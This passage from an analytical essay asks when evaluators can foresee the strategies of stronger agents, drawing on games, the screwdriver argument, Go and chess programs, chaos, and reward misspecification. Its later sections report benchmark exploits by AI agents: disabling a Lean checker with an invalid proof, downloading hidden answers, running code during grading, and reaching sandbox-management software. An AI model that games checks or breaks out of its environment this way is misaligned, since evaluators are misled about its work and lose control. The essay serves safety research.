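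According to one comment on *Agency in Conway's Game of Life*, a forum discussion of this problem, the random part of the grid would soon settle into "ash", a scattering of small stable or repeating patterns. The agent would have to clear the ash before it could build anything, and at the time nobody knew how to do that or had shown that it was impossible. By October 2021, according to a later comment, experiments had made a space-clearing mechanism look much more likely, perhaps one reliable enough to succeed more than 99 per cent of the time. Life had been Turing complete all along, but nobody could work out from that alone what an agent in one corner could achieve.

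Mathematicians have found a finite pattern in Life that can arise only from itself, so no agent can build it if it isn't on the grid at the start. A domain can therefore let agents combine strategies without limit and still limit the outcomes they can reach, including what they can build.

In other work on card games, the players make choices. In *Magic: the Gathering is as Hard as Arithmetic* (2020), a player chooses a number each turn and encodes it on the tape, and the machine then searches for a solution to an equation containing the chosen numbers. Dalaklis and Fields (2026) go further in *Riftbound is Turing Complete*, which covers a newer card game. A player called Jayce chooses to build and run the machine in a single turn, using a loop of cards that supplies more resources with each repetition. Dalaklis and Fields prove that no general procedure can determine whether a strategy of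 this kind will win the game that turn. The construction requires an opponent who scores on schedule and never interferes with Jayce's cards.

Dalaklis and Fields consider only strategies in which each step depends on the state of the game. Without this restriction, the result would be trivial. A tic-tac-toe player could adopt the strategy "run this program, and concede if it halts". The outcome of that strategy is undecidable in general, but only because of the program the player runs, so tic-tac-toe is still a narrow domain.

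### The uses of a screwdriver

The biologist Stuart Kauffman and several colleagues have argued that some strategies are impossible to list even in principle. Their usual example is a screwdriver, which can tighten screws, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. *Beyond Reductionism Twice* (2013) sets out the basic argument, and *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, 2022) extends it to AI.

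1. A screwdriver has an indefinite number of uses. There may not be infinitely many, but nobody can know them all in advance.
2. The uses have no natural order, unlike the whole numbers.
3. Nobody can deduce one use from another. An engine block makes a good paperweight, but it doesn't follow that its corners can crack coconuts.
4. Therefore no procedure can list all the uses, or search for a new one.
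5. An algorithm can only make deductions from the categories it starts with, so it can't discover new uses, although living things can.

The lack of a natural order is a weak reason to think that a list is impossible. Any use that a person can describe in 100 letters and spaces appears somewhere in an alphabetical list of all such strings. The list would have about 10^143 entries, most of them gibberish. Searching it and checking which entries work would be a serious obstacle, as it is in chess or the Magic machine.

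The third premise is true, but it is about deducing one use of an object from another *use*. People can often deduce a use from an object's *properties*, as Roli and colleagues accept. A program can work out that an engine block will crack a coconut if it knows that the block has hard, sharp corners, that hitting breakable things against such corners breaks them, and that coconuts are breakable. Roli and colleagues claim instead that no list of properties and rules is ever complete.

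They illustrate this with Lego. The bricks fit together only in certain ways, so the possible models are combinations of known parts, however many there are. Once a child has sticky tape and a cutter, the bricks can take any shape and join at any angle, and the original rules no longer cover all the possibilities. This is a good description of a route outside the model. But an evaluator who learns about the tape and the cutter can add them to the model, and the physics of plastic was already understood. The example shows that a particular list was incomplete, but it doesn't show that every list must be.

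*Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition* (2024) draws the much stronger conclusion that mathematics based on set theory can't be used to deduce the future of evolution. It argues that since nobody can list the uses of an engine block or a screwdriver, nobody can prove that the two sets of uses are the same or different. This argument goes too far, because mathematicians routinely reason about sets that no procedure can list, such as the set of programs that never halt.

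The claim about algorithms has held up worst. *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, a reader's forum question, raises the objection that learning systems find unexpected ways to reach their goals without being given a list. Roli and colleagues had anticipated this, replying that the designers still choose the data and the measure of success, so the possibilities are implicit from the start. But Layzell's evolutionary algorithm used the printed tracks of a circuit board as an aerial, though nobody had included aerials in the scoring formula. Roli and colleagues also treat mathematical insight as beyond algorithms, which is hard to maintain now that OpenAI's models have proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4.

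This makes the argument less reassuring. Evaluators' lists of uses are still probably incomplete, but the argument no longer gives a reason to think an AI system couldn't find the missing uses.

### A coarser list

The best reply to the screwdriver argument is to fix a goal and describe the uses less finely. To open a tin of paint, for example, someone could lever off the lid with the screwdriver, pierce the tin, hit it until it splits, or give the screwdriver to a neighbour in exchange for opening the tin. There may be other ways, but probably not hundreds. Most of the endless uses either serve other goals or differ only in details, such as the angle of the blade.

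Researchers already write lists of this kind. Psychologists call the things an environment offers an animal or person "affordances". *Towards a logic of affordances* (Gruszczyński, Menchón and colleagues, 2025) treats an affordance as a relation between an actor, an object and an environment, which depends on properties such as height, weight and skill. Ten actors, 20 objects and five environments give only 1,000 combinations to check for each kind of action. The instructions used in *CreativityBench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents repurpose tools, require exactly six non-overlapping uses of each part of an object, one normal and five for emergencies.

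The instructions also exclude rare uses, which is sensible for a benchmark but less so for an evaluator worried about a stronger agent. The reply also weakens as the goal broadens. *A Holistic, Non-algorithmic View of Cultural Evolution* (2014) gives the example of tying a screwdriver to a stick to make a fishing spear, then renting it out for 5 per cent of the catch. "Use it as a point" covers the spear, and "rent it to someone" covers the business. But if the goal is to make money, the evaluator has to consider everything anyone might combine with a screwdriver.

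### When combinations outrun the examiners

*Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) models tool-making composition across a whole economy. In the model, people create new ideas by combining old ones, and each success becomes an ingredient for further combinations. For example, once someone has invented the light bulb, others can use it in desk lamps and headlights.

The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* works through an example that starts with 100 ideas. People test every pair they haven't tried before, and 1 per cent of the pairs turn out to be useful. Rounding down each time gives these figures:

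| Round | Ideas available | New pairs to test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 4,950 |
| 1 | 149 | 6,076 |
| 2 | 209 | 10,710 |
| 3 | 316 | 28,034 |
| 4 | 596 | 127,540 |
| 5 | 1,871 | 1,572,075 |
| 6 | 17,591 | 152,963,460 |

If each test costs $1 million, an annual budget equal to the entire output of the United States in 2020, about $21 trillion, would pay for 21 million tests a year. That is more than enough for round 5, but round 6 would take more than seven years and round 7 about 57,000 years. Weitzman concludes that the ultimate limit on growth is people's ability to process potential new ideas, because they will never run out of ideas to process.

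Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) get a similar pattern from a model in which people combine or modify the goods they have. A very long period of slow change leads, with probability one, to an explosion, and they use this to explain the Industrial Revolution. In a domain like this, an evaluator could see few surprises for centuries and conclude, just before the explosion, that there was little left to find.

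The model depends heavily on the assumption that 1 per cent of pairs are useful. The economist Jones also starts from a practically infinite number of combinations, but lets them vary in quality. If quality follows a bell curve, half of all combinations are better than average, but someone whose best idea is five standard deviations above average would have to try more than three million to find a better one. The rapid increase in the number of combinations can then roughly offset the growing difficulty of improvement, leaving steady growth.

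Weitzman's count also includes many inventions that an evaluator would put under one heading. Desk lamps, spotlights and headlights are three new products but only one kind of strategy, putting a light where someone needs it. So 153 million untested pairs don't imply close to 153 million gaps in a coarse list.

Even so, the model describes a real disadvantage for the evaluator, who has to rule out every combination, while the agent needs only one that works. A more capable agent can't examine every combination either, since 266 ideas can be combined in about 10^80 ways, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. But an agent that can better judge which combinations are promising will examine some that the evaluator never considered.

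### Which surprises depend on composition?

A move can be unforeseen even if it isn't combined with others. In one round of rock, paper, scissors, a player makes a single move, and the opponent still can't predict it. Being able to combine moves also doesn't guarantee that any will be unforeseen. If an agent wants to turn on the third lamp as quickly as possible, everyone knows that it will flip the third switch, even if the rules allow a sequence of any length.

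An unlisted strategy usually requires some composition, because an evaluator who has listed every action has also listed every one-action strategy. The exception is a domain with too many actions to list. For example, someone forging a HAWK signature may submit only one string of digits, and all the combining happens in the calculation that produces it. The composition doesn't have to be unlimited, since zugzwang surprises novices in chess under tournament rules, which eventually end every game. Unlimited composition isn't sufficient either, because the ten lamps allow endless sequences but no strategy that an evaluator would miss.

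A route outside the model can be a single action, such as pressing a button on a box with unknown wiring. Unlimited composition doesn't guarantee such a route. Life, for example, supports any computation, but considered only as a set of rules, it has nothing outside it. In a physical setting, though, composition can make these routes much easier to exploit by joining effects that would be useless separately. The tracks on Layzell's circuit board could pick up radio waves from the start, but they were no use to the algorithm until it connected them to transistors that amplified the signal.

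## Whether greater skill still pays

An agent may gain nothing from being able to combine its actions without limit. An adult who never loses at tic-tac-toe already gets the best result any player can force, so a cleverer strategy would not help. On this view, a domain is rich if greater skill would still improve an agent's results, and narrow otherwise.

### Headroom

Headroom is V* − V, where V is the best result the evaluator can reach and V* is the best result possible in the domain. When headroom is zero, other strategies may match the evaluator's best result, but none can beat it, including strategies nobody has thought of.

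Like any outcome bound, this bound holds only for the domain as the evaluator has described it, so it doesn't cover strategies outside that description, such as bribery. It also depends on the opponent, because a player with no room to improve against a perfect opponent may still have some against a fallible one. In tic-tac-toe, perfect play guarantees only a draw, but a player who knows which mistakes a particular child tends to make can win more often than one who picks any safe move.

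Chess players measure skill with Elo ratings. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 0.91, and a lead of 1,000 points gives 0.997. Another 1,000 points would raise the score only to 0.99999. Skill can therefore keep rising long after results against a given opponent have almost stopped improving.

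The formula is less reliable for very large rating gaps. In *When do brains beat brawn in chess?*, an amateur rated about 1100 puts the chance of beating the chess program Stockfish at 1 in 1.3 million, which corresponds to a gap of about 2,450 points. The amateur thinks the real chance is probably lower, roughly the chance of stumbling on a bug in Stockfish's code, but checking this would take too many games to be practical.

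Headroom also doesn't imply that there are new strategies to find. A pocket calculator beats any person at multiplying ten-digit numbers, but someone with a pencil and enough time could get the same answers by a method taught in school. Similarly, the improved attack on seven-round AES was hundreds of times faster than the best earlier one but was the same kind of attack. Zero headroom rules out a better route within the model, but a lot of headroom may mean only that a stronger agent will do familiar things faster or with fewer mistakes.

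### Sanders and Yudkowsky on chess

Ted Sanders (2023), in *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?*, argued that this is mostly what happened in chess. (ANI is artificial narrow intelligence, which is good at one task, and AGI is artificial general intelligence.) His main example was AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. After less than a day of training, it was beating the chess engine Stockfish. Sanders would have bet his life savings that AlphaZero could win 100 games against all the world's grandmasters working together before they won one.

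But AlphaZero found no secret shortcut to winning. It rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries, and experts could understand the purpose of most of its moves. Similarly, Sanders expected a superintelligence advising on paperclip production to recommend good equipment, cheap metal and sensible factory locations, as a management consultant would, but with better judgement.

Sanders also argued that superhuman skill can't make up for a large material disadvantage. AlphaZero's rating was about 3500, and the grandmaster Larry Kaufman had estimated that a pawn is worth about 200 points. Sanders estimated that playing without a queen would lower AlphaZero's effective rating to about 1500, so a grandmaster rated 2500 should reliably beat it. Under the Elo formula, the grandmaster's expected score would be 0.997 per game.

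Yudkowsky replied that weaker minds are at a greater disadvantage in domains that are more complicated and less well known. A superintelligence couldn't beat a short computer program at formal tic-tac-toe, whereas twenty-first-century Russia could easily use tanks to conquer the eleventh-century world. He placed chess between the two, but much closer to tic-tac-toe.

Another commenter thought it at least as likely that the returns to intelligence diminish faster in complicated domains, which would make the weaker mind's disadvantage smaller. The commenter also objected that the Russian example includes an entire modern economy, and that two hundred people with modern knowledge but no equipment might not conquer the eleventh century so easily.

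Yudkowsky's case that greater skill still gives an advantage is stronger for domains that are poorly known and have regularities to discover than for domains that are merely complicated. Nim is a simple game, but before its winning rule was published in 1901, anyone who knew the rule would have had a huge advantage over everyone who didn't. A lottery can have very complicated machinery and still give a clever player no advantage.

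Sanders and Yudkowsky were also arguing partly about different things. Sanders was mainly asking whether a stronger agent's methods would look familiar, while Yudkowsky was mainly asking how badly the weaker side would lose. A weaker player can lose every game even if the stronger player uses only familiar methods.

### New concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero may have learned more chess concepts new to people than its games suggested. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) looked for concepts that AlphaZero used and people didn't.

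AlphaZero's neural network represents each position as a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues treated a concept as a direction in the space of these lists. They looked for directions that distinguished the line of play AlphaZero chose from the lines it rejected, preferring those that used as few of the numbers as possible. They then kept only the concepts that contained information specific to AlphaZero's games compared with human games and that another program could learn and use.

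Four grandmasters rated above 2600 tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Each player had only 12 or 16 puzzles at each stage, so these percentages amount to 13 correct answers out of 52 before and 24 after. The fourth grandmaster improved by one puzzle. The study had no comparison group, and the later puzzles may have been easier. The low starting scores are better evidence, since some of the world's best players missed most of AlphaZero's moves.

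In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, to provoke a pawn attack, and then brought it back. The detour used an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakened the defence of the opponent's king, which let AlphaZero sacrifice its queen several moves later. The grandmaster understood the idea after seeing the analysis and called it clever.

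Schut and colleagues acknowledge that provoking a pawn in this way isn't new. It may be new to combine it with a slow queen sacrifice, which goes against the usual advice to keep the most valuable piece. AlphaZero's move could be an unlisted strategy if the list is as detailed as a grandmaster's, but it is only an unforeseen move if the list has coarse entries such as "weaken the king's defences". Sanders was right that people could recognise the ideas, but they did so after seeing them.

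### Go after AlphaGo

Go is the next test of Yudkowsky's reply, since it is much larger than chess. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. During the match, Yudkowsky (2016) noted in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins* that professionals had judged some positions even, or better for Lee, when AlphaGo was probably well ahead. They expected a strong player to build a visible lead in territory, but AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning, so a half-point win counted as much as any other.

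Yudkowsky considered AlphaGo's play a small-scale example of strong cognitive uncontainability, because people couldn't recognise some of its moves as strong even after seeing them. Go's rules are completely known, so the facts the professionals lacked were consequences of those rules, whereas the air conditioner example involves unknown physics. He later warned that AlphaGo's loss in the fourth game partly invalidated his analysis, because some of its strange moves were simply bad.

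According to a commenter on Sanders's essay, the best Go programs now open differently than people did in 2015. They often invade a corner early at the 3-3 point, which is on the third line from each edge. People already knew this move but had rejected it as bad so early in the game. Human players have since adopted the programs' opening sequences.

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues analyzed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. Move quality improved significantly after superhuman programs arrived, and players also made more moves that nobody had made before in the same position. Sanders found no such jump in accuracy in world championship chess in the 2000s or 2010s.

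The contrast fits Yudkowsky's claim that larger domains leave more for a stronger agent to find. But chess programs improved gradually over decades, and players learned from them along the way. Go programs went from losing to professionals to beating the world's best within a few years, so human play would have improved more suddenly even if the total amount to learn had been the same in both games.

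Superhuman Go programs still have room to improve, and a much weaker player can exploit their weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program specifically to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, although it didn't play Go well in general. Its most successful strategy was to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surround the ring. KataGo didn't detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones. People have learned this strategy and beaten top programs with it.

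A single rating per player can't describe these results. KataGo beats strong amateurs and the adversary beats KataGo, so the Elo formula implies that the adversary should beat those amateurs easily, but it doesn't. A perfect player would have had no weakness for the adversary to exploit, so the case supports the claim that unlisted routes to a better result need headroom. However, the adversary found this route despite having less general skill than KataGo. An evaluator who considers only what a stronger agent might do would overlook attacks of this kind.

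### Playing without a queen

Sanders's prediction about a missing queen seemed safe in 2023. Ordinary chess programs are poor at playing with a handicap because they evaluate each move against the opponent's best reply. When every move loses against perfect play, this gives them little basis for choosing moves that a human would find hard to answer. Even so, the amateur who played a handicapped Stockfish drew after about 20 games and won after about 30 more.

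Developers then adapted Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, for games in which it starts without some of its pieces. Joshi (2025) describes one of the main improvements in *Search-contempt*. The program searches a tree of possible continuations, and it normally gives more and more visits to the moves that turn out best for each side. In Joshi's version, it does this for the opponent's moves only until a position has had a fixed number of visits. After that, it picks the opponent's moves at random, each with a probability equal to its share of those visits.

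Suppose the limit is ten visits, and the program has used seven on a natural reply and three on a stronger but less obvious one. From then on, it calculates as if the opponent plays the natural reply 70 per cent of the time, even if deeper search shows that this reply loses. This makes it worthwhile for the program to set traps that a perfect opponent would avoid.

Joshi compared the two methods in games without a queen against a fixed opponent. The numbers are win percentages:

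| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search | Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.43 | 36.76 |
| 800 | 35.25 | 57.81 |
| 20,000 | 25.40 | 81.73 |

With ordinary search, more computing power eventually made the program *worse*, because it found the refutations of its own best traps. Someone who had tried only this method might have concluded that a program could achieve at most about 35 per cent without a queen. When more computing power stops improving results, the cause may be the method rather than a lack of room for improvement.

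Kaufman, who helps to run the Leela handicap programs, reported in March 2025 that the version without a queen had beaten a grandmaster 5–0 at blitz, in which each player has only a few minutes for the whole game. In *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, he estimated that in rapid games, with at least ten minutes per player, it was an even match for a player with an official rating of about 2355, some 850 points higher than Sanders's figure. By that estimate, a grandmaster rated 2500 would score about 0.70 against it, a clear advantage but far below 0.997.

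Later results also favoured the program in fast games. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, only drew a match against Leela in bullet chess, which is even faster than blitz, when Leela started without its queen. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that he also lost blitz matches by 14–2 when Leela started without a knight and by 9.5–4.5 when it started without a rook.

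Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a contest with a smaller handicap, in which Leela started without its queen and the human without a knight. International masters and grandmasters played more than 400 blitz games, with three minutes per player plus one second per move. Only grandmaster Jeffery Xiong had a winning score, 20–14.

People do much better with more time. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin consistently beat Leela without its queen when he had eight minutes plus three seconds a move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) covers games in which the humans had at least 90 minutes and Leela played at blitz speed. Without a rook, Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5, for a performance rating of 2321, about 600 points below its level in blitz. By Sanders's rule, losing a rook (usually worth five pawns) should have reduced a 3500-rated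 program to 2500, so the rule, if anything, overestimated the program's strength in slow games.

Sanders may therefore still be right about a grandmaster who has several hours to think, and about AlphaZero as DeepMind built it. But he used the example to argue that even superhuman intelligence can't overcome such a disadvantage, and in fast games a program designed for the task often overcomes it. He had estimated the effect of losing a queen from the value of a pawn in ordinary chess, and that estimate isn't an outcome bound. HAWK's designers were in a similar position when they had only an estimate based on known attacks.

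Leela's win rate is much more surprising than its method. Leela avoids exchanging pieces, keeps the position complicated and waits for mistakes. The amateur who played Stockfish had already suggested that a grandmaster might do better than a program by setting traps. The strategy was on the list, but people had badly underestimated how well it could work.

The weaker player can also reduce the headroom. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess, took about ten attempts to beat Leela when it started without its bishops and knights. The commenter exchanged pieces until Leela had much less opportunity to use its skill and so few moves that a beginner could check each one for danger.

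### Chaos and noise

Greater skill can also stop helping because a task is too hard, rather than too easy like tic-tac-toe. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, distinguish tasks so easy that people already do them almost perfectly from tasks so hard that even a superintelligence couldn't do them well. They argue that chaos puts many predictions in the second group.

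In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the initial error is ε and it grows at rate λ, a forecast stays within a tolerable error Δ for a time

T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/ε).

The length of a reliable forecast grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision, so better measurements help very little. If the error doubles every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days. Quantum uncertainty also sets a minimum for the initial measurement error ε that no intelligence can reduce. After about ten days, historical averages predict the weather better than simulations do.

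Heninger and Johnson think that chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable too, which would make people harder to manipulate. This is less certain, because they cite chaos in single neurons and small networks, but nobody knows how much of it affects what a person does.

In *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues that intelligence often matters less as strategy games become more complex, because noise grows and numbers and resources count for more. He suggests that in the computer game *StarCraft*, a 30-second head start would probably be enough for great human players to consistently beat a superintelligence. He gives no experiment to support this, and the games without a queen are a reason to distrust such guesses.

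Pure noise limits what every strategy can achieve, including the unlisted ones. Suppose a coin toss decides half of all chess games, whatever the players do. A player who would normally score 0.997 per game against an opponent now scores about 0.75, so a lead of 1,000 Elo points shrinks to about 190. Even a player who won every game not decided by a toss would lead by only about 191 points.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a similar argument about real tasks in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They suggested that trained people are already close to the irreducible error in forecasting events such as elections and in persuading others to act against their own interests, so AI would not do much better. Irreducible error is the error that remains even with the best method, because the outcome is partly random. Their claims are predictions, not outcome bounds,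 since nobody has calculated the irreducible error of an election.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), written with Rishi Bommasani, they call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that human and organisational change, more than capability, will determine how fast AI has its effects. This is a limit on speed, so a domain could have plenty of headroom even if the people in it take years to use it.

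The usual reply to the argument from chaos is that an agent can choose plans that don't depend on predicting chaotic events. One of Hoel's readers points out that nobody needs to know next week's weather if their plan works in any weather. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay makes the same point about pinball, one of the essay's examples of chaos. An expert can't predict the ball's path far ahead, but keeps it in the parts of the table where the flippers can control it.

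Suppose someone is planning a party and there is a 50% chance of rain. A party in the park is worth 10 if it stays dry and nothing if it rains, while a party in a hall is worth 8 either way. If they consider only the park, the expected value is 5. Thinking of the hall adds 3, raising it to 8. A perfect forecast would then add only 1 more, by letting them use the park on dry days.

Another commenter goes further, suggesting that chaos makes a system easier to control, since a tiny push can eventually have a large effect. But the agent would need to know the system's state precisely enough to choose the right push, as with the pebble and the Moon, or keep observing and correcting. Other agents may also counteract its pushes.

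Chaos limits forecasts more than it limits results. An event planner who can't predict the weather months ahead can still book a hall so that rain doesn't matter. An evaluator who relies on chaos to hold back a stronger agent would have to be sure that the agent has no similar way to succeed without a forecast, and a proof that the weather is unpredictable doesn't show that.

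## Which criterion predicts unlisted routes

Domains that fit any one of the five criteria are easy to find, and counterexamples are only slightly harder to find. A fair comparison would require scoring each domain on the criteria before an agent acts, then counting the unlisted strategies the agent uses.

### A fair test

The evaluator would first describe a domain, score it on all five criteria and list every kind of strategy they could think of. Agents of differing ability would then pursue the same goal in that domain. Judges who didn't know which agent had produced which result would compare each successful route with the list and mark it as listed, unlisted or outside the model. After enough domains, the evaluator could see which criteria had high scores where the surprises occurred and low scores where they didn't.

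The agents have to differ in ability because the prediction is about what a *stronger* agent will find. If weak and strong agents all find the same unlisted route, the evaluator's list was poor, but finding the route did not require greater ability.

The evaluator also has to decide in advance how specific each entry must be. An entry such as "cheats somehow" is too vague because it covers every possible exploit. One workable rule is that each entry must name what the agent would use and how that would lead to the goal, as in "edits the scoring program so that every answer passes."

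No published study appears to have run the whole test. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) came closest, while addressing a more practical problem. AI agents sometimes get a high score on a benchmark, a set of tasks used to measure their ability, by exploiting how the score is produced instead of doing the tasks. This is called reward hacking. The BenchShield program reads a task's files before any agent attempts the task and lists the possible exploits. The paper compares these lists with the exploits that human annotators had separately identified in recorded runs.

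On the Terminal-Bench 3 benchmark, the lists contained the right broad class for 80 per cent of the steps in these exploits, but the exact channel for only 43 per cent. On SkillsBench, another benchmark, the figures were 93 and 67 per cent. How complete a list looks therefore depends on how finely the judges describe an exploit.

In one recorded run, an agent had to prove a theorem in Lean. It submitted an invalid proof in a file that also switched off Lean's core check, and received full marks. An entry like "interferes with the checker" covers this, but "edits the checker's files" doesn't, because the change was in the agent's own submission. BenchShield has seven broad classes, including one for results that pass the checks without meaning what the benchmark intended. That class comes uncomfortably close to covering any kind of cheating.

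The comparison isn't a fair test for other reasons too. Zheng and colleagues based the classes on exploits already reported by researchers, and they meant to count only steps that someone could have spotted in the task's files. This excludes most routes outside the model, although one was counted anyway, when an agent reached the software that managed its sealed-off environment, which no task file mentioned. The annotators also found a recurring weakness that the study's categories didn't cover. Some benchmarks run any code in the agent's submitted file when they load it, so the agent can act while the benchmark is grading its work. The study also didn't compare agents by ability, so it can't show whether stronger agents find more of the routes that the lists omit.

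### Eight domains compared

Without a proper test, the best substitute is to score some well-known cases. In the table below, "yes" means the criterion would have predicted an unlisted route from what people knew before the agent acted. Under room for skill, "yes" means nobody had shown that the best known result was the best possible. "Hindsight" means the domain had the property but the evaluator had no particular reason to think so. The simulator is Feldt's model of aircraft landing on a carrier, and the Nim player knows the winning rule.

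| Domain | Too many states to check | Rules incomplete | Omitted causes in reach | Unlimited combinations | Room for skill | Unlisted route that appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal tic-tac-toe | No | No | No | No | No | None |
| Nim, 100 heaps | Yes | No | No | No | No | None since 1901 |
| Othello | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | None reported with the 2023 solution |
| Formal chess | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Borderline: AlphaZero's pawn provocation before a queen sacrifice |
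| Formal Go | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Unlisted strategy: the ring attack on KataGo |
| HAWK | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Unlisted strategy: the lattice symmetry attack |
| Landing simulator | Yes | Hindsight | Hindsight | No | Yes | Route outside the model: a braking force too large to store |
| Ten-transistor circuit | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Route outside the model: radio reception |

Some of these scores are debatable. The size criterion predicts the radio only if we count possible wirings instead of parts. Ten transistors have 30 terminals, which can be sorted into connected groups in about 8 × 10^23 ways, but anyone who counted only the parts would have answered "no". All the scores are also judgements made with the outcomes already known. People remember several of these domains because of the surprises, so the table can't show how often surprises happen in general.

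Size predicts unlisted routes in every domain except tic-tac-toe. It therefore misses no domain in the table that has them, but it wrongly predicts them for Nim and Othello and can't help an evaluator choose between the other domains.

The incomplete-rules and omitted-cause criteria both predict the unlisted route in the transistor circuit, and both miss those in Go and HAWK, where the agents needed only the published rules. Their columns are identical, so these eight cases can't show which criterion is better. They would differ for the pebble and the Moon, because no model of the pebble's effects is complete. The incomplete-rules criterion would therefore wrongly predict an unlisted route, but the omitted-cause criterion would not if it includes the control and feedback conditions.

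The unlimited combination criterion correctly predicts unlisted routes for HAWK, where an attack can include any calculation, but it misses Go, the simulator and the circuit. In the simulator, Feldt's controllers needed only one enormous braking force. The criterion gives no false positives in the table, though it would give one for the ten lamps, which allow endless sequences of switch flips but no interesting strategies.

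Room for greater skill has the best record, with no misses and one false alarm (Othello). But it would miss a route that only equals the best honest result. Zheng and colleagues describe a task in which an agent had to work out which records belonged to the same customer. One agent did this from the data, while another downloaded the hidden answers from the Internet and copied them into the required format. Both received full marks. Someone who had seen only the honest run would have concluded correctly that no agent could score higher, but this would not have helped them predict the download.

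The rows for Othello, chess and Go are a bigger problem, because they have the same five answers but different outcomes. No rule based only on these yes-or-no answers could get all three right. Go may contain more undiscovered patterns than Othello, or researchers may have put more effort into attacking Go programs, but the table has no column for either possibility.

### Nine flawed objectives

Experiments can avoid some of the bias that comes from choosing famous cases. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) is an early controlled study of how exploits change as agents become more capable. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize reward. The researchers trained agents on a flawed objective and separately measured their performance on the true one. They varied ability mainly by changing the size of the agents'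 neural networks, by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand.

| Setting | Actions | Flaw in the objective | True reward fell | Abrupt shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Any acceleration | Too small a penalty for accelerating | No | No |
| Traffic | Any acceleration | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Any acceleration | Average speed replaces commuting time | Yes | Yes |
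| Traffic | Any acceleration | Speed counts only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| Covid policy | 3 | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| Covid policy | 3 | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| *Riverraid* (Atari game) | 18 | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| *Riverraid* (Atari game) | 18 | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Insulin dosing | Any dose | Health risk replaces cost | Yes | No |

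As the networks grew, the true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those five, the agent's behaviour changed abruptly at a certain size.

The clearest example is a self-driving car that has to join a busy motorway from a slip road. The researchers wanted short commuting times but rewarded a high average speed. Agents with small networks merged, which slowed the other cars slightly, while those with large networks stopped on the slip road and stayed there. Suppose 20 cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, and a merging car would slow everyone to 28. The average speed of all 21 cars is 28 if the car merges and 20 × 30/21, or about 28.6, if it stops. Stopping therefore earns a higher reward, even though the stopped car never completes its commute.

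The abrupt change in Covid policy happened with only three actions available: tightening the restrictions, loosening them or leaving them alone. Agents with larger networks tightened them earlier, before there were clear signs of infection. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but it would have been politically damaging, which the flawed objective didn't measure. *Riverraid* has 18 actions, and neither of its objectives produced a shift. If the number of actions were a good predictor of where behaviour will change, the shift should have appeared in *Riverraid* rather than in the Covid setting.

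These settings differ in much more than their number of actions, so the comparison is crude. In a better-controlled experiment, Pan and colleagues kept the traffic setting and network size fixed and varied how coarsely they rounded the agent's chosen acceleration. Finer rounding gave the agent more actions to choose from. As the rounding became finer, the flawed reward stayed about the same but the true reward fell. A larger set of actions can therefore lower the true reward within one domain, even if counting actions is a poor way to compare domains. But finer control might only have let the agent do the same thing more precisely, so the result doesn't show that it found a new kind of strategy.

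The type of flaw seems to matter more. Four objectives included the right considerations but gave one of them the wrong weight, and the true reward fell in one of these cases. The other five changed what was measured, by leaving out a consideration, replacing one, restricting where one counted or adding a penalty, and the true reward fell in four of them. With only nine cases, this difference could be chance. If the five drops had been spread at random among the nine objectives, a split at least this uneven in the same direction would have occurred one time in six.

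The omissions were in the objective, not in the model of how the domain works, so this also isn't evidence for the omitted-cause criterion. The traffic simulator represented commuting times adequately, but the agents got no reward for keeping them short. Dharna and colleagues distinguish between a flawed objective, which the designer must rewrite, and an environment with too few constraints, which needs bug fixes or explicit limits. They call the boundary fuzzy because the rewards and the constraints together define the task.

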